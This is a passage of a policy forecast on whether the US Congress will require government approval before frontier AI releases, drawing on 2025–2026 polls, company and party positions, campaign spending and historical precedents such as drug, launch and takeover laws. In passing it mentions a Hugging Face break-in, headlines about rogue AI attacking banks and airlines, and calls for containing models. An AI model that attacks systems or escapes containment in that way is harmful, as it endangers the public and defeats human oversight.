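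California's experience suggests that a proposal to restrict releases can end as a reporting law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative study, recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. The next year lawmakers passed SB 53, which imposed reporting duties but didn't ban releases, and Newsom signed it.

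## Who supports and who opposes an approval law

An approval law would probably be popular, but few of the people who want federal AI rules are asking for one. Most of the companies, think tanks and politicians who want such rules favor compulsory testing or a power to stop a dangerous model, and would otherwise let developers release models when they like. Public opinion is therefore a weaker guide to the odds of an approval law than the large majorities suggest.

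### What voters say about approval and testing

The survey closest to this question is a January 2025 poll of Americans that the AI Policy Institute conducted for Transformer. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, 73% supported requiring companies to adopt safety and security standards for advanced models and to get approval from a government board before deployment. The board would certify that a company had properly accounted for extreme risks. Democrats and Republicans supported the idea equally. But the proposal combined standards with approval, so respondents who liked the standards but distrusted the board could not judge the two separately.

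Testing is even more popular. Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, polled 504 likely voters in Ohio and 501 in Iowa between 19 and 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*). Government safety testing before deployment had the support of 85% in Iowa and 87% in Ohio. A voter could easily support that and still think the company should decide whether to release the model after seeing the results, as companies do under voluntary testing.

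Inquire asked voters about ten measures, and at least 73% supported each one. More voters supported government testing than supported banning chatbots from giving self-harm instructions, but it is hard to believe that they care more about testing. They were probably agreeing with anything that sounded protective.

Support falls when a question mentions a drawback. The table compares Inquire's two state polls with *Trump and AI* (2026), a national online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15 and 16 September.

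| Voters | Choice offered | All | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Safety, or innovation | 76% to 12% | 73% to 18% |
| Iowa | Safety measures even if the US isn't always first, or innovation first with fewer rules | 67% to 24% | 50% to 39% |
| Ohio | The same choice as in Iowa | 67% to 26% | 56% to 38% |

Among Republicans, safety leads by 55 points in the first row but by only 11 and 18 in the others. The samples differ, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But opponents of an approval law would campaign on delay, bureaucrats and China, so the lower figures are a better guide to how Republican voters would respond.

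Voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. Fox News (2025) polled 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 15 December. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, but that they had little agreement on who should be in charge. Agreement was stronger in autumn 2026, when a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll suggested a regulator. *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that 74% wanted a "bipartisan government agency" to do the job, though the word "bipartisan" probably increased support. CAISI, the office most likely to get the job, is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary took Fable off the market.

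The public worries less about China than policymakers in Washington do. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

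Transformer's December 2026 poll on the presidential election found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown, according to its headline. Supporting a slowdown is different from supporting an approval law, because a president could slow AI by limiting chips or training without checking releases, and an office that approved models quickly would hardly slow AI.

### What the companies want

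In June 2026, OpenAI proposed mandatory tests that officials couldn't use to block a release. It also objected that month, when GPT-5.6 went only to approved customers, to making government-controlled access the long-term default. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This would come close to government approval if officials judged the safeguards, but Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement among laboratories.

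Anthropic's Dario Amodei goes further and wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protections against political favouritism. The lack of those protections affected his company in June. Under such a power, a company could still release a model if officials didn't object. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed compulsory tests and a government veto, the two main parts of an approval system, but neither has asked for a rule that every model must be approved before release.

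The positions of Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX are less clear. All but Microsoft signed the September accord, and all but Meta have testing agreements with CAISI. These companies evidently accept voluntary tests or self-policing in some form. But that is weak evidence of whether they would fight a government veto, because a company might well sign a voluntary accord in the hope of avoiding compulsory rules.

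Some politicians are suspicious of AI companies that ask for regulation. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when AI executives called for more oversight in September, Vice President JD Vance said it felt like a "Trojan horse". Vance worries that large companies want burdensome rules because smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply. The worry has some basis, since OpenAI could keep technical experts in Washington while officials tested GPT-5.6, and a start-up might not be able to. But a law could exempt small developers, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act put its heaviest duties on the largest companies.

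### The arguments and their replies

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), published by the centre-left think tank Third Way, makes the fullest case for approval. Its argument starts with safety. Developers can walk away from voluntary testing whenever they like, and Sexton thinks nobody would tolerate that for other products that can kill people. Sexton wants reviews to be mandatory and models that fail them to be kept off the market.

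Sexton's examples are medicines, nuclear technology and cars. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government orders recalls afterwards. A stronger objection is that a review might not have caught the one failure officials acted on. Fable's filters had held up in long testing before launch, some of it by the government, so an approval office would very likely have approved it. Sexton accepts that clearing a model is "an assessment, not a scientific fact" and wants testing to continue after release. Approval is easier to defend for open-weight models, because officials can't recall them if the assessment is wrong.

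**Predictability.** Sexton argues that arbitrary interventions slow innovation more than a known procedure would, and some opponents of licensing agree that unpredictability is a problem. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. Londoño, at the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes an approval process like the FDA's for drugs but wants Congress to replace the informal system with a statute that covers only significant risks and puts checks on the regulators.

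But a statute makes decisions predictable only if someone can write down the standard. If officials couldn't say in June what would satisfy them, Congress can't copy their standard into law and would have to let an agency develop one. Developers might wait years to learn what counts as safe, though in the meantime they would have more protection than Anthropic had, including deadlines, written reasons and a court to appeal to.

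Supporters and opponents of an approval law both fear political abuse, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. The Center for American Progress points out that because the August framework is unpublished, officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a company in which his family had invested. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override whenever the executive branch restricts a model under any law.

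In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, a piece for the free-market James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) argues that requiring government approval is itself dangerous. China began requiring platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the system to public generative AI in 2023. According to Loesel, regulators then started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics, so registration became a form of licensing. Loesel warns that an American office might likewise begin by asking for safeguards against hacking and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

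China is an imperfect guide, because its government already censored speech and its courts don't restrain it. Loesel's more general point, that whoever controls a release can extract concessions, has held up better, since Anthropic had to make the government several promises to get Fable back. Supporters of a statute can reply that the government obtained those promises without one. On 7 May, Loesel proposed voluntary testing by CAISI as an alternative, five weeks before Commerce used export controls against a company that already had a CAISI agreement.

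The disagreement is about what happens when officials do nothing. Officials who want to punish a company under an approval law can just not act on its application, whereas under a blocking law they have to issue an order, give reasons and probably defend them to a judge. People who fear abuse therefore have good reason to prefer a blocking power. The Center for American Progress does ask for a temporary power to restrict models, which is weaker than approval, while Third Way wants the government to have the power of approval.

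**Delay.** Developers release new models every few months, and Sexton concedes that the FDA can take years. In June it approved a sunscreen ingredient that Europeans and Asians had long used. Sexton proposes time limits on decisions, and early access for the organisations that defend critical infrastructure. Slow officials would still delay a release unless the law let the company go ahead once they missed the deadline, and such a law would require only notice and a fixed wait.

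Londoño warns of regulatory capture, in which an approval agency would come to serve the companies it regulates. The problem is worse for private verifiers because the developers they audit pay them, and Sexton admits they could become rubber stamps. Moving the decision into CAISI removes those payments but puts the power closer to the White House. Sexton doesn't choose between the two, but wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year either way, because a regulator that depends on developers for its expertise will find it hard to contradict them.

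Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain, and an American approval rule wouldn't delay Chinese models. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, responds that California's frontier AI law has been in force since January and the state still has many of the world's leading AI companies. That is a fair answer to people who say any regulation will lose the race, but it is weak evidence about approval, because California's law never makes a company wait. The June delay of GPT-5.6 is more relevant. It lasted 13 days, which is short compared with a lead of several months, but a three-month wait could use up much of that lead.

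### How far the incidents of 2026 changed minds

Voters were already cautious about AI before any of the year's incidents. The poll showing 73% support for approval dates from January 2025, and the Fox News poll from December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters taken between 27 February and 3 March, 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and 34% disagreed (Washington Times, 2026). None of these polls repeats a question from before the incidents, so they can't show whether the break-in at Hugging Face or the recall of Fable changed public opinion. Opinion on the simpler questions had little room left to move.

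Politicians and companies changed their positions more visibly. The administration had scrapped Biden's reporting requirement, but after Mythos it began discussing government vetting. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Subramanyam wanted rules on containing models. Senator Schiff favoured independent monitors in September and by December favoured approval, though he may have had several reasons. Trahan says an updated FRONTIER Act, which would let officials pause a model, responds to fast-changing risks, including AI that improves itself. Sexton's memo uses the Fable affair as its main example of voluntary review failing.

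Vance moved the other way, if at all, growing more suspicious of executives' motives as they warned more loudly about their own products. People on both sides have also taken the June interventions as proof of what they already believed, since the interventions showed that officials will act without a statute and that they can act badly.

In mid-November Fortune ran headlines saying that four major American systems had failed within six days and that the White House was starting to admit that rogue AI was attacking banks and airlines. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Apart from Transformer's December poll, the surveys described here predate both events. It is too early to say how the cryptographic findings will affect anyone's position. They could strengthen the argument for checking models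 before companies use them internally, because a rule about public release doesn't cover a discovery made during testing. The administration can also cite them as a success for cooperation, since both companies told the government first.

### The parties after the midterms

Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate in November and take control in January 2027. Trahan says the party can't wait for the 2028 election, and wants to start by turning the agreement on catastrophic risk into law. The updated FRONTIER Act would put evaluators inside the largest laboratories, but it wouldn't require approval before each release. Since Democrats need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, a bill milder than Trahan's is more likely than a stricter one.

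The election result doesn't clearly show what voters think about AI. According to Trahan, voters in 10 states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres and chose limits in all but one case. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that these voters wanted a pause on AI itself. Krueger is an AI researcher who founded a group called Evitable and wants to stop AI by targeting chips. Some voters surely agree, but people also have reasons unrelated to AI to object to a large building next door. In an October Heatmap Pro poll cited by Stanciuc, 71% said they would oppose a data centre near their home. A member of Congress could satisfy many of those voters with a law about electricity bills.

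Unions also influence the Democratic side. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, said in October that it was writing its own AI bill. Its president, Liz Shuler, accepts that "data centers will be built", so unions may not want the same law as people who want a pause. Several new campaigns are trying to shape the Democrats' AI policy too, including one started by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who lost a race for Congress in June.

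Republicans are divided in a different way. Trump has praised the companies' self-policing, and Vance, who told European leaders in Paris in February 2025 not to burden AI with rules, welcomed cooperation with the companies instead of regulation. Yet Republicans are among the sponsors of the kill-switch bill and the SAFE outline, and Josh Hawley has twice proposed some form of licensing. Republican voters are less worried about regulation than their leaders are. In *Trump and AI*, 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, while 77% approved of his presidency. Most of the difference came from the 42% who weren't sure about his handling of AI, and only 18% disapproved of it. A Republican politician who wants AI rules can therefore argue for them, but has little reason to fear losing a primary for staying quiet.

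Polls disagree about which party has the advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that Republicans had a small edge on handling AI in a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage and found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted regulation. Inquire found a tie in Iowa and a four-point Republican lead in Ohio, within the poll's margin of error. This uncertainty could help a bipartisan bill, because neither party would be giving the other a clear electoral advantage, but it also makes it easier for both to postpone the issue.

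### Campaign money

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups friendly to the industry before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections, and a dark money group can do so without naming its donors. The largest network, Leading the Future, had raised $125 million to oppose candidates of both parties who favour regulation. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* names its backers as Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The network copied the approach the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024.

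Brockman's role makes OpenAI's position unclear. The company says it wants mandatory testing, and Brockman joined the November call for limits, but he also helped pay for a campaign against candidates who want AI regulation. He may support federal rules but oppose state ones. Legislators may give more weight to his campaign spending than to these public statements.

Leading the Future and its rival Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Over two-fifths of that, about $21.3 million, went to supporting or opposing Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature. The figures are from The Intercept, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

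The networks then grew more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, described AI super PACs changing tactics after a backlash from both parties. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash in late October. Its ads often didn't mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found one AI-funded ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

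The donors would presumably have argued their position on AI in the advertisements if they thought voters shared it. But they can still influence a law without persuading the public. A member of Congress who saw $21.3 million spent on one House primary knows that sponsoring an approval bill might draw heavy spending against them. Bores' defeat is weak evidence that such spending works, since candidates lose primaries for many reasons, but the threat can still influence members if it worries them.

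### The 2028 race

The winner of the November 2028 presidential election will take office after both deadlines in this forecast. The campaign can still affect what Congress does before then, because candidates who sit in Congress may want a vote they can cite, and others may prefer to leave the issue unresolved so they can campaign on it.

Stokel-Walker profiles eight possible candidates. Vance, a Republican, is the clearest opponent of heavy regulation, but his strong distrust of large technology companies makes him an unreliable ally for them. Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed California's bill to restrict dangerous releases and signed its milder successor, which suggests that he prefers reporting duties to a government veto over releases. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters call it essential or important for 2028 candidates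 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Because the question combines the two issues, though, a candidate could respond with a retraining programme and say nothing about frontier models.

In *2028*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, expects AI to be the election's "number-one issue" and compares the moment with 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt offered a new social contract. Lehane adds that the technology is moving too fast to know which AI questions will matter. That uncertainty is more relevant to an approval law, because a campaign about unemployment would press Congress to do something quite different from a campaign about hacked banks.

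### Why popular rules often fail to pass

AI came last among 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). Bores' new organisation commissioned the poll and had no reason to want that result. Trahan cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor in their choice for Congress. Both findings can be right, because people may say that AI matters when asked about it and still care more about prices when they have to choose between issues. Politicians respond mainly to the issues voters put first. In Inquire's poll, more than seven in ten voters said they would be more likely to support a Senate candidate who backed AI safety measures, but they could say so without ranking AI safety above other issues.

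Gun background checks are a familiar example of a popular policy that Congress did not pass. In 2013, polls put support for checks on all gun buyers at around 90%, but the Senate's bill to expand them got 54 votes and needed 60. The minority of voters who opposed it cared more, organised better and remembered how their senators had voted.

AI regulation also faces the problem that the majority agrees on the goal but not on the means. Some supporters want to require approval for every model, others want a kill switch, private auditors or a halt to data centres, and many would accept anything labelled a safety measure. A senator can vote for the mildest of these and tell voters that the problem has been dealt with. Opponents don't have to agree on an alternative, since they win if nothing passes.

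The same imbalance has helped the safety side defend existing laws. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, polled voters three times in 2025 on overriding state AI laws and found overwhelming opposition in both parties. Congress didn't override the laws. Voters got what they wanted because it required no action from Congress, whereas an approval law would.

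## How earlier informal controls on technology became law, or did not

Congress has often legislated on a technology only after officials had begun controlling it with whatever powers they had. Five American cases give a rough idea of how often Congress replaces such controls with a statute, and how long it takes. It eventually did so for private rocket launches, new drugs and foreign takeovers of American companies, but not for encryption or recombinant DNA experiments. Only the rocket law passed quickly enough to suggest that Congress could enact an approval requirement for AI by the end of 2028, and conditions for that law were unusually favourable.

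### Private rocket launches

Between 1963 and 1982, American rocket makers built launch vehicles only under government contract. In September 1982, Space Services launched the country's first privately funded rocket, Conestoga, on a test flight from an island off Texas. No agency was in charge of licensing private launches, so the company had to deal with 18 agencies and 22 federal statutes, according to the Federal Aviation Administration, which now licenses launches.

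Export law apparently filled part of the gap, as it did for AI in June 2026. According to Knowledge (XXG), which seems to be a copy of an online encyclopedia, the State Department was uncomfortable using export licences to control launches and wrote to the Transportation Department that it would prefer a dedicated law. The letter reportedly persuaded the Reagan administration to accept legislation. This is a weak source for an important detail, and the official history, the FAA's *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry*, doesn't mention export licences. It does describe how Reagan tried to simplify the process himself. In May 1983 he promised to regulate private launches only as far as public safety and the country's obligations required, and in February 1984 he put the Transportation Department in charge by executive order.

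The industry and members of both chambers of Congress wanted the arrangement written into statute so that a later president couldn't change it, according to The Space Review's *Congress and commerce in the final frontier (part 1)*. A version of the bill had been before the House since 1982, and the final version became law on 30 October 1984, just under 26 months after Conestoga flew.

U.S. Congress' *Commercial Space Launch Act* (1984) bars anyone from launching without a licence, which puts it at level 5 on the ladder. The Transportation Secretary must decide on an application within 180 days, but a missed deadline doesn't allow the company to launch. The Act also freed companies from needing separate launch permits from other agencies, with a few exceptions, and gave them hearings and access to the courts. Companies therefore exchanged many uncertain permissions for one. They had little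 to lose from a licence because the Outer Space Treaty, which has no equivalent for AI models, already required private launches to have government authorisation.

### Drugs

The first federal drug law, in 1906, let companies sell a medicine without telling the government beforehand. To get it off the market, officials had to prove that its label was false. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how hard this was in the case of Banbar, a diabetes remedy made from horsetail weed. The government produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury sided with the seller.

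A stricter bill reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled. In 1937, according to the FDA chronology *Time Line*, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, many of them children, because it contained a poisonous solvent. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. The FDA has written that this was neither the first nor the last time Congress finished a public health bill "only after a therapeutic disaster".

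The 1938 law made companies show that a new drug was safe, but officials had to act to stop it from being sold. An application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless officials postponed that date, to the 180th day at the latest, or refused the application after offering a hearing. A company that filed on 1 March and heard nothing could start selling on 30 April. In the terms used here, the law combined compulsory notice with a power to block a release, though the FDA calls it "pre-market approval". Companies filed more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years, according to the FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, so letting unanswered ones take effect mattered a good deal.

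Congress reversed that default in 1962. By then, doctors in Western Europe had linked the sleeping pill thalidomide to thousands of babies born with malformations. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. Newspapers reported this in July. Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence that many drugs worked, so reformers had proposals ready. The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962), which became law on 10 October, barred companies from selling a new drug without an approved application, however long officials took to answer.

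Each of these laws replaced a weaker statute, so the drug case is poor evidence of how fast Congress turns informal practice into law. It is better evidence of the order in which Congress grants powers, since officials could block a new drug 24 years before companies needed explicit approval to sell one.

### Foreign takeovers

In May 1975, as oil-exporting countries were buying American assets, President Ford created the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) by executive order (National Archives, *Executive Order 11858*, 1975). Its purpose, according to a Treasury memorandum quoted in *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (Jackson, 2020), was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". The committee had met only ten times by 1980, and Congress did not give anyone the power to block foreign takeovers until 1988. An informal arrangement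 can therefore delay a statute instead of leading to one, and some supporters of voluntary AI review probably hope it will delay AI legislation.

Congress did pass one law quickly. Critics doubted that agencies had the legal authority to collect the data Ford's order required, so in October 1976, 17 months after the order, Congress clearly gave the president that authority. The law gave officials no say over whether a deal went ahead. Doubts about legal authority can lead Congress to act quickly, and might do so for AI, but Congress may fix only the specific gap in authority.

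In the 1980s officials influenced takeovers anyway. When a Japanese company tried to buy an American specialty steel maker in 1983, the Defense Department classified the steel maker's metals, and the buyer withdrew. Two years later another Japanese company completed its purchase of a ball-bearing maker after agreeing to keep production in the United States. These episodes look a lot like the summer of 2026, because officials used a power meant for something else in the first case and extracted a promise in the second.

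The first real blocking power, the Exon-Florio amendment, took three years of negotiation. Reagan vetoed the first version of the trade bill that carried it, partly because of how broadly it defined national security, and signed a narrower one in August 1988. The amendment let the president stop a takeover if there was credible evidence that it threatened national security and other laws were inadequate. The Treasury's 1991 rules did not require companies to report their deals, but most did because the government could force the sale of an unreported acquisition at any later time.

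The 1988 statute didn't require approval, but it gave companies a strong reason to seek the government's assent before closing a deal. A law that let officials pull an AI model off the market at any time might likewise lead developers to seek approval before release. The law would then strengthen approval in practice without requiring it. The effect would depend on whether approval protected a developer from later action. For many years companies treated a CFIUS clearance as final, and business groups objected in 2006 when the government reserved a right to reopen one.

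Congress strengthened the system twice more. In 2006 a Dubai company tried to take over operations at six American ports, and members of Congress responded with more than 25 bills. The law that resulted, passed in July 2007, gave CFIUS itself a basis in statute. In August 2018, concerned about Chinese purchases of technology companies, Congress passed another law, which made notification compulsory for some deals. Congress had still not imposed a general requirement that foreign investors wait for approval, 43 years after CFIUS was created.

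### Encryption

In the 1990s Americans could use encryption of any strength within the United States, but companies needed a licence to export strong products. Few companies wanted to make one version for Americans and another for everyone else, so the export rules also affected what Americans could buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how the Clinton administration used this leverage to promote "key recovery", under which a third party would hold a spare key that police could obtain. From December 1996 a company could export a moderately strong product without key recovery only if it was also developing one that had it. Officials granted these licences for six months at a time and could refuse to renew them if the company fell behind on that work.

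Industry and privacy groups asked Congress to loosen the rules. Members introduced seven encryption bills in 1997 and 1998, and none became law. In the next Congress, a bill to relax export controls had 257 cosponsors, well over half the House. Five committees each approved a different version, some of them contradictory, and the bill never reached the floor. An AI bill could likewise have a majority of the House as cosponsors and never get a vote.

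The administration itself then removed most of the pressure by letting companies export strong encryption without spare keys. It announced the change in September 1999 and published the rules the following January. Some control remained. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) still listed a review of products "in advance of sale" among the policy's principles.

Foreign competition had made the old rules hard to defend. By June 1999, researchers had counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. One American company had a Swiss firm rebuild its program from a printed book, which was legal to export. The government also faced *Bernstein* and similar lawsuits, and courts disagreed over whether encryption code was protected speech (Congressional Research Service, *Encryption Export Controls*).

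### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some feared that they might accidentally create a dangerous germ, so scientists called for a pause in certain experiments. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended safety precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976, which at first bound only scientists it funded. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that other federal agencies soon adopted them and that most companies chose to comply.

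A statute looked likely in 1977, when Time's *Doomsday* referred to "impending federal legislation" that would cover industry laboratories. The administration wanted a law because a committee of federal agencies had concluded that only a law could bind every researcher. Members introduced 12 bills in that Congress. One bill in each chamber passed its full committee, but neither reached the floor.

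Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, attributes much of the bills' failure to lobbying. He writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that scientists turned against the bills after reading their heavy penalties, and that legislators gradually lost interest. The chambers also disagreed about preemption. The House bill would have overridden local rules, while Senator Edward Kennedy, who sponsored the Senate bill, wanted to let local governments set stricter ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* suggested in 1978 that Kennedy's position might be one reason for the legislative confusion.

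The case for a law also weakened over time. Experts came to think they had exaggerated the risks, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines repeatedly between 1978 and 1982. Meanwhile, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked regulators to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private companies. Fredrickson considered this a helpful alternative to a new law.

### The lags and outcomes

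| Case | First control | Trigger for the statute | Statute | Years from first control | Power in the statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private rockets | Improvised clearance, 1982 | Conestoga's difficulties | 1984 | 2 | Approval |
| Drugs | Weak statute, 1906 | Elixir deaths, 1937 | 1938 | 32 | Officials can block; silence means yes |
| Drugs | The same | Thalidomide, 1962 | 1962 | 56, or 24 from the 1938 law | Approval |
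| Foreign takeovers | Executive order, 1975 | Japanese purchases, 1980s | 1988 | 13 | President can block |
| Foreign takeovers | The same | Dubai ports deal, 2006 | 2007 | 32 | Same power, with CFIUS now in statute |
| Foreign takeovers | The same | Chinese technology purchases | 2018 | 43 | Same power, plus some compulsory notices |
| Encryption | Export leverage for spare keys, from 1993 | None led to a law | None | Relaxed after about 7 | None |
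| Recombinant DNA | Research guidelines, 1976 | None led to a law | None | Relaxed from 1978 | None |

Congress passed some control on release or completion in three of the five cases, or 60%. Only the 1962 drug law and the 1984 launch law meet the definition of approval by statute, so 60% overstates how likely codification was.

### Why some controls became law

Visible deaths best explain why the drug laws passed so quickly. DNA research caused no such deaths, and its danger remained hypothetical and then seemed to shrink. But informal controls can become law without a disaster, as they did after the Dubai ports affair and the Conestoga launch, in which nobody died. The AI incidents of 2026 fall between the drug and DNA cases. A break-in at another company is an actual harm, unlike the germs that biologists feared, but Congress can put off responding to it much more easily than to 107 deaths.

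Each group's attitude toward legislation depended on what it would have to give up. Launch companies wanted a statute because they already needed permission from too many offices. Software companies wanted one to free them from controls, and no longer needed it once the administration loosened those controls. Biologists preferred guidelines that they had helped to write. Clearer rules might appeal to AI developers, as they did to launch companies, but AI developers could also get relief without a statute if officials stopped making informal requests.

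Foreign competition has been a reason to restrict foreigners and go easy on American producers. Europe's Ariane rocket strengthened the case for helping private American launch companies, and foreign encryption made American export controls look self-defeating. Fear of Japanese and Chinese buyers led to tighter rules on takeovers. An approval law for AI would mainly burden American producers, so foreign competition is a reason against one.

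The executive branch could also make a statute seem unnecessary. The Clinton administration changed its export rules, and Califano asked regulators to apply the DNA guidelines to industry. Trump could do something similar by publishing the August framework or leaving the next few releases alone. Reagan's launch order didn't satisfy Congress, but in that case the companies themselves wanted a guarantee that would outlast the president.

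AI looks more like encryption than like rockets because officials have relied on export law for leverage at home, foreign products are beyond their reach, and the administration can relax its demands without Congress. Fears about recombinant DNA faded within a few years, but AI systems are becoming more capable of harm. A serious AI accident could quickly make the drug laws the better comparison.

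The cases give more support to the prospect of approval in practice than to approval written into law. Officials bargained over foreign takeovers for years before they had the power to block them. The Clinton administration pressed for spare encryption keys from 1993 until the end of the decade, and the DNA guidelines were still in force when Johnson described them in 1982. An informal arrangement that began in June 2026 could easily last until the end of 2028 without a statute. But the encryption case also shows that the government can choose to give up most of a control, so the arrangement may still end early.

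### How many of the lags would fit

If the Commerce Department's directive of 12 June 2026 counts as the first control on AI releases, Congress has about 18 and a half months from that date to meet the strict deadline of 1 January 2028, and about 30 and a half months to meet the loose one at the end of that year. No lag in the table is short enough for the strict deadline, and only the 26 months for rockets is short enough for the loose one. That lag would put an AI statute in early August 2028. The next shortest, 13 years for takeovers, would put it in 2039. Counting from late April, when the White House opposed the wider Mythos preview, wouldn't change which lags fit.

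The 1976 law on investment data took only 17 months, and a new law that took as long would meet both deadlines. The 1976 law is a fair precedent for giving CAISI a right to information about new models, but not for making developers wait to release them.

Congress can move much faster after a shocking event, as the next table shows. The final column assumes, purely for illustration, that a similar event involving AI happened on 5 December 2026.

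| Event | Time until the statute | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about thalidomide, July 1962 | About 3 months | March 2027 |
| Elixir deaths, autumn 1937 | About 8 months | August 2027 |
| Dubai ports dispute, February 2006 | 17 months | May 2028 |

Two of these lags would fit before the strict deadline and all three before the loose one. But they are counted from a triggering event, which may never happen for AI, and only the thalidomide scandal led to an approval law. In the drug cases, reformers had also begun work earlier. Their bill was already four years old in 1937, and Kefauver had held hearings before 1962. The AI bills of 2026 might serve the same purpose even if none passes, because Congress tends to use existing text when it is in a hurry.

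### Problems with the comparison

Five cases are too few to support a percentage, and they are not a random sample. Adding genetically modified crops, for example, would lower the share that became law, because their developers have consulted the FDA voluntarily since the 1990s without a statute requiring it. Famous statutes are also easier to find than informal controls that officials quietly dropped, so any list compiled from memory probably overstates how often Congress acts. The three takeover laws are not independent evidence, since each built on the previous one.

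The starting dates are also partly a matter of choice. Encryption exports needed licences long before 1993, and the 1975 order on takeovers set up a committee that at first did little. The Defense Department's intervention in 1983 is a closer match for June 2026, and counting from then shortens the wait for a power to block takeovers from 13 years to five. Five years is still too long for either deadline.

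AI is also developing much faster than most of these technologies did. The first launch under the 1984 Act was in March 1989, more than four years after the Act passed, whereas AI companies released at least nine frontier models in the second half of 2026. Officials and developers will therefore have many more chances to disagree in two years than their predecessors had, and a crisis could come sooner. But fast progress can also delay a law, because sponsors have to keep rewriting their bills, and it doesn't reduce the time committees need or the number of votes a bill must get in the Senate.

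Finally, Congress used to pass more laws. It numbers them in order during each two-year term, so the numbers give a rough measure of its pace. The drug law of October 1962 was number 781, the launch law of October 1984 was number 575, and the takeover law of August 2018 was part of number 232, the annual defence bill. Those numbers imply averages of about 37, 26 and 12 laws a month since the start of each term. The decline is smaller than it looks, because Congress now puts more into each law, as it did with the 2018 defence bill.

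## What forecasters expect and how to build an estimate

Published forecasts put the chance of a federal veto or licence for frontier AI at 10% to 44%. Much of that range comes from differences in how the questions are worded, and some comes from markets with very few traders. The forecasts on questions closest to an approval law predate June 2026. The newest figure on any related question is from late July, before the August framework and the Democrats' midterm victory, so a current estimate has to be built from its parts. The author's inputs give a 0.5% to 10.5% chance that Congress will enact an approval requirement by the end of 2028, and a 24% to 66% chance that developers will in practice be waiting for approval at that point.

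### Forecasts of a veto, a licence or a law

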